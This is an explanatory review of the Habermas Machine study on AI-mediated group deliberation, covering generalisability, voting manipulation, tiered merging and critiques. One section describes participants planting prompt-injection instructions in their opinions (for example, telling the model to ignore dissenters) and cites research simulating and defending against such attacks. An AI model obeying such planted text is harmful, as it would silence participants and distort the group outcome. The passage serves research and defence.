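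Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on preferences ChatGPT generated for invented people and found that the Schulze method could choose statements well outside this core. They did not test the Habermas Machine's own drafts, which may be less divisive because of the model's training. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that organisers could change the voting rule to give minority voices more weight.

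## How far the results carry over to real deliberation

Tessler and colleagues ran the assembly to test external validity, and they describe its results as comparable to those of the crowdsourced cohorts. They see no reason to think the findings depend on anything particular to the UK, and they conclude that the approach could probably "generalize to different groups and contexts".

That conclusion combines three inferences: from 200 participants to the UK population, from the UK to other countries, and from an experiment to an assembly whose recommendations have political consequences. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but there is little for the second and almost none for the third.

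### From the sample to the UK population

The best evidence that the results carry over is that the assembly and the crowdsourced cohorts behaved alike, although they were recruited differently. Tessler and colleagues also found similar results with propensity weighting, which gives more weight to participants from under-represented parts of the population. The supplement section they cite for this appears to deal with the comparison with human mediators, so they may not have applied the weighting to the other experiments.

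The recruitment quotas did not cover political views or past votes, which matters if people with different political commitments respond differently to mediation. Suppose 20 percent of people with weak political views change sides during a session, but nobody with strong views does. If half the population has strong views, 10 percent of a politically representative sample would change sides. In a sample where only a fifth have strong views, 16 percent would, even if the sample matches the population on age, income and region.

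The assembly was also small. For a percentage near 50, a simple random sample of 200 people has a margin of error of about seven points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07). The uncertainty after deliberation is probably greater, because members of the same group influence one another. Support for easier asylum reached 51 percent in the assembly, which is too close to 50 to show that most UK residents would support it after deliberating.

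The machine may also work better for some people than for others. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that its training data had too few people over 65. They take the assembly's similar results as a sign that the machine can work despite such gaps, but they call for separate tests on different parts of the population. They also warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The simulated election would then predict those people's votes less accurately, and an average across the whole assembly could hide the problem.

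### From the UK to other countries

Every participant in the study lived in the UK, and the questions were about British politics and society. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether the findings apply elsewhere. The GovLab's report on the February 2025 talk in Boston also included different cultures among its open questions.

The procedure might work in another country even if the trained machine did not. People anywhere could write opinions privately, criticise a draft and vote on a revision. But the machine's reward model learned from UK residents' rankings of statements about UK questions. The researchers used 12 topics kept out of its training data to test it on new subjects, but not on people from another country. Organisers abroad could train new models or use a general-purpose chatbot, but the published results come from a different system.

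People's willingness to use AI for this purpose may also vary. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the DeepMind study with a less encouraging one, in which 1,850 German participants assessed how useful AI would be for six deliberation tasks. They did not see any AI output, so their answers reveal more about expectations than about how they would react to a good group statement. (The paper also describes all 5,734 participants in the DeepMind study as a representative sample, which is true only of the assembly's 200.)

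Low expectations could still cause problems for organisers. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, warn that introducing AI where people distrust it could damage trust in the whole process. They compare it to electronic voting, where the technology exists but distrust has held back adoption. The paper comes from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies.

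### From an experiment to an assembly with political consequences

Governments and other organisations have held more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar panels worldwide, according to Chwalisz and colleagues. The DeepMind assembly differed from a typical full assembly in several ways.

| Feature | DeepMind assembly | Typical full assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three hours for nine questions | Often several days on one subject |
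| Information | No briefings or expert testimony | Briefing material and questions to experts |
| Contact between members | None | Discussion in small groups |
| Result | Separate statements from each group | Recommendations from the whole assembly |
| Recipient | Researchers | A government or other organisation |

The assembly produced roughly 40 final statements on each question, and the researchers report no step that combined them. Its 200 members therefore never had to settle on a recommendation as a whole group.

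Tessler and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their machine can't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate a discussion, and it may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. They recommend using it only as part of a larger deliberative process, with carefully selected participants and safeguards such as expert testimony.

Tessler has since been more explicit about how much the method leaves out. At the Boston talk, Jose L. Marti of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the machine helped people reach agreement through reasoned argument or merely refined the common ground they already had. Tessler replied that the approach was "minimally deliberative" and lost some of the emotional cues and personal bonds of a face-to-face meeting. He saw potential in combining AI with traditional discussion. The 2026 paper describes one possible way to do this, in which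 a human facilitator uses the machine to draft statements and edits them before the group sees them.

The researchers presented that paper at a workshop in April 2025 and first published it that August. In it, they ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and whether the machine could keep the public's trust when its results were politically contested. The 2024 article had already named good faith as a condition for fair debate, but the later paper treats it as an open question. The assembly could not answer that question because its members had little to gain by misrepresenting their views.

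### Strategic voting and planted instructions

The earlier example of a group of five shows what dishonest participants could gain. In that group, a gradual rise in the minimum wage (B) beats both an immediate rise (A) and no change (C) by three to two.

If A's two supporters pretend to like B least, C beats B by four to one, A beats C by three to two, and B beats A by three to two. The Schulze method then eliminates B and leaves A and C tied. If the tie is broken at random, A's supporters have given up a guaranteed compromise for an even chance of getting their favourite or least favourite statement.

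Participants could misrepresent their preferences directly when they vote. To influence the machine's simulated election, they would have to write misleading opinions, for example by calling a policy unacceptable when they could accept it. Tessler and colleagues write that the effects of such behaviour are hard to predict because the system is complex, but that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. They call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

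A participant could also try to influence the language model through a prompt injection attack, by hiding an instruction in text that the model is supposed to treat only as content. For instance, an opinion about prisons might include a sentence telling the model to ignore everyone who disagrees. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. How well the attacks worked depended on the balance of opinion in the group and on their rhetorical strategy. He also studied a defence that combines an attack detector, a structured representation of each opinion and further training of the model.

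The tests used general-purpose models, so they do not show how easily an attack would succeed against the Habermas Machine. A draft that followed a planted instruction might lose the machine's simulated election, and the participants could vote against it. But the reward model also takes the participants' text as input, so an attack might affect which drafts are selected as well as how they are written.

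### Merging the statements of small groups

The DeepMind study tested groups of at most five people. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues suggested that a newer language model could handle hundreds of people at once, since Gemini 1.5 could take in about a thousand opinions together. They were more cautious in their 2026 paper, warning that maximising endorsement in a very large group could produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included any that nobody had expressed.

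They propose merging statements in tiers instead. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine finds common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the ten clusters. This would take 111 rounds of mediation: 100 at the tables, ten in the clusters and one at the top. Residents could read the statements at every level to see where a point was kept or dropped.

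The study did not test this proposal, and even a single table would be twice the size of the largest groups the machine mediated. Tessler and colleagues say the proposal needs testing in real-world settings, but they do not specify who would vote or write critiques on behalf of a table at the higher levels.

Merging statements in tiers could amplify any unfairness at the first level. Suppose 30 percent of the residents oppose a plan, with three opponents at every table. If each table's statement reflects only its majority, the clusters receive 100 statements in favour, none of which mention the opposition. The opponents' view can reach the top tier if the tables' statements give it proportional weight.

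A minority could even prevail if its members were seated in the right places. If a simple majority decides at every level, a view needs the support of only six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of the 1,000 residents. Random seating would make this very unlikely, but letting people choose their tables could make it a real risk.

Other research has found that language models tend to under-represent minorities when they summarise many opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that their summaries can change with the order of the contributions. In a tiered system, the result might depend on the order of the statements as well as on how participants were grouped.

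### Whether private mediation counts as deliberation

Some critics argue that we would learn little about deliberation from the assembly even if a larger trial confirmed every result. The political theorist Palomo Hernández objects that participants act alone and never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees. He believes this removes the exchange of reasons that makes a process deliberative, and he attributes any change of opinion to the machine's prediction of what people will accept.

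*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues more cautiously that high rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine simply found wording that everyone could accept. The paper calls the result "underdetermined" because the data fit both explanations. The before-and-after ratings show that some people changed their positions, but not why.

Palomo Hernández also thinks the design overvalues agreement. On his reading, Habermas requires participants to be open to agreement but not to reach it. He points out that Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. Habermas also held that any outcome must remain open to challenge, but Palomo Hernández believes the machine's final statement closes the discussion.

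Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, in *Ethics and Information Technology*, also starts from Habermas's theory. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another.

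Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground does not have to mean a single shared opinion. A statement can describe a range of views, and people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". In the 2026 paper, they give the example of a statement that describes where the group agrees and where it still differs, which could set the agenda for a later discussion. They also write that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise, revise or reject, and that the system is not meant to make binding policy on its own.

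The method need not end in consensus, but the 2024 study was not designed to count settled disagreement as a success. If members came to understand their differences perfectly but nobody changed sides, group agreement would not rise. The voting rule always produces a winning statement, even if every member dislikes all the candidates, so only the separate agreement ratings could show that the group had found no common ground.

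The reply does not address the lack of contact between members. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra criticises the study for not measuring trust, empathy or respect between participants. Sætra also worries that people may examine a statement less critically if they assume a machine is neutral. Tessler and colleagues consider it an open question whether trust between participants is needed for a good proposal or for its long-term acceptance, and the assembly provides no evidence either way.

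### Institutions and political elites

A good group statement would not guarantee political change. In *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, the political scientists Nyhan and Titiunik draw attention to institutions and political elites. Even if mediation brought the public closer, politicians could ignore the result or benefit from keeping people divided.

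Palomo Hernández doubts that adding more individual participants would give the machine's results much democratic legitimacy, because its procedure has no role for parties, unions and other organisations that connect small panels to the wider public.

Tessler and colleagues respond in part by arguing that digital mediation could include many more of the people affected by a decision. But a government would not be obliged to act on an assembly's recommendations just because the assembly was larger. They also advise embedding the machine in a broader process, which leaves most of this institutional work to the organisers.

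### Effects on citizens' own abilities

Chwalisz and colleagues value assemblies partly because they give people practice in democratic skills. They identify seven "deliberative muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They judge a tool mainly by whether its users keep the skill once the tool is gone. Someone who trains with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, but other tools leave people less capable without them.

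They criticise the Habermas Machine for removing the friction of meeting people who disagree and the sense of being accountable to them. They contrast it with the Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, where testimony from people affected by the law was among the most consequential moments. They are also wary of letting AI summarise a group's discussion. One facilitator told them that sorting ideas into themes together was "the heart of the process".

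Members of the DeepMind assembly still had to explain their own views, judge competing statements and write critiques themselves, which probably exercised self-reflection and reasoning. In the study's surveys, participants often reported learning about the issue and other people's views. But they did not practise dialogue, and the machine wrote every shared text.

The study did not measure whether people became better or worse at deliberating. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that many tools have not been tested for this, so they have to reason about the likely effects. Researchers could test for such effects by having former users of the machine and a comparison group hold an ordinary discussion, then comparing how well each group listened and gave reasons.

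### Later uses

There is no documented case of an assembly with real authority using the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025 that its designers had not released it to the public and that only they had used it, in their own experiments.

Others have since taken up the idea on a small scale or in a different form. Newspeak House's *Democratic AI Series #1* advertised a workshop on deliberative democracy "with the Habermas Machine", run by two of the college's fellowship candidates. The programme included factual briefings, open debate, joint drafting of group statements and a final vote, several of which the DeepMind assembly lacked. The event was informal and had no power to decide anything.

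*Habermolt* (2026) presents a related system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The paper's premise is that AI mediation still limits how much people can take part, because they have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. Chwalisz and colleagues object to AI representatives in general because using them gives people no practice in deliberation.

Organisers have used other AI tools in actual citizens' assemblies. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly used a tool called Dembrane to help with translation and summaries. The members still deliberated with one another, in seven languages, and at the end of the day each received a summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed.
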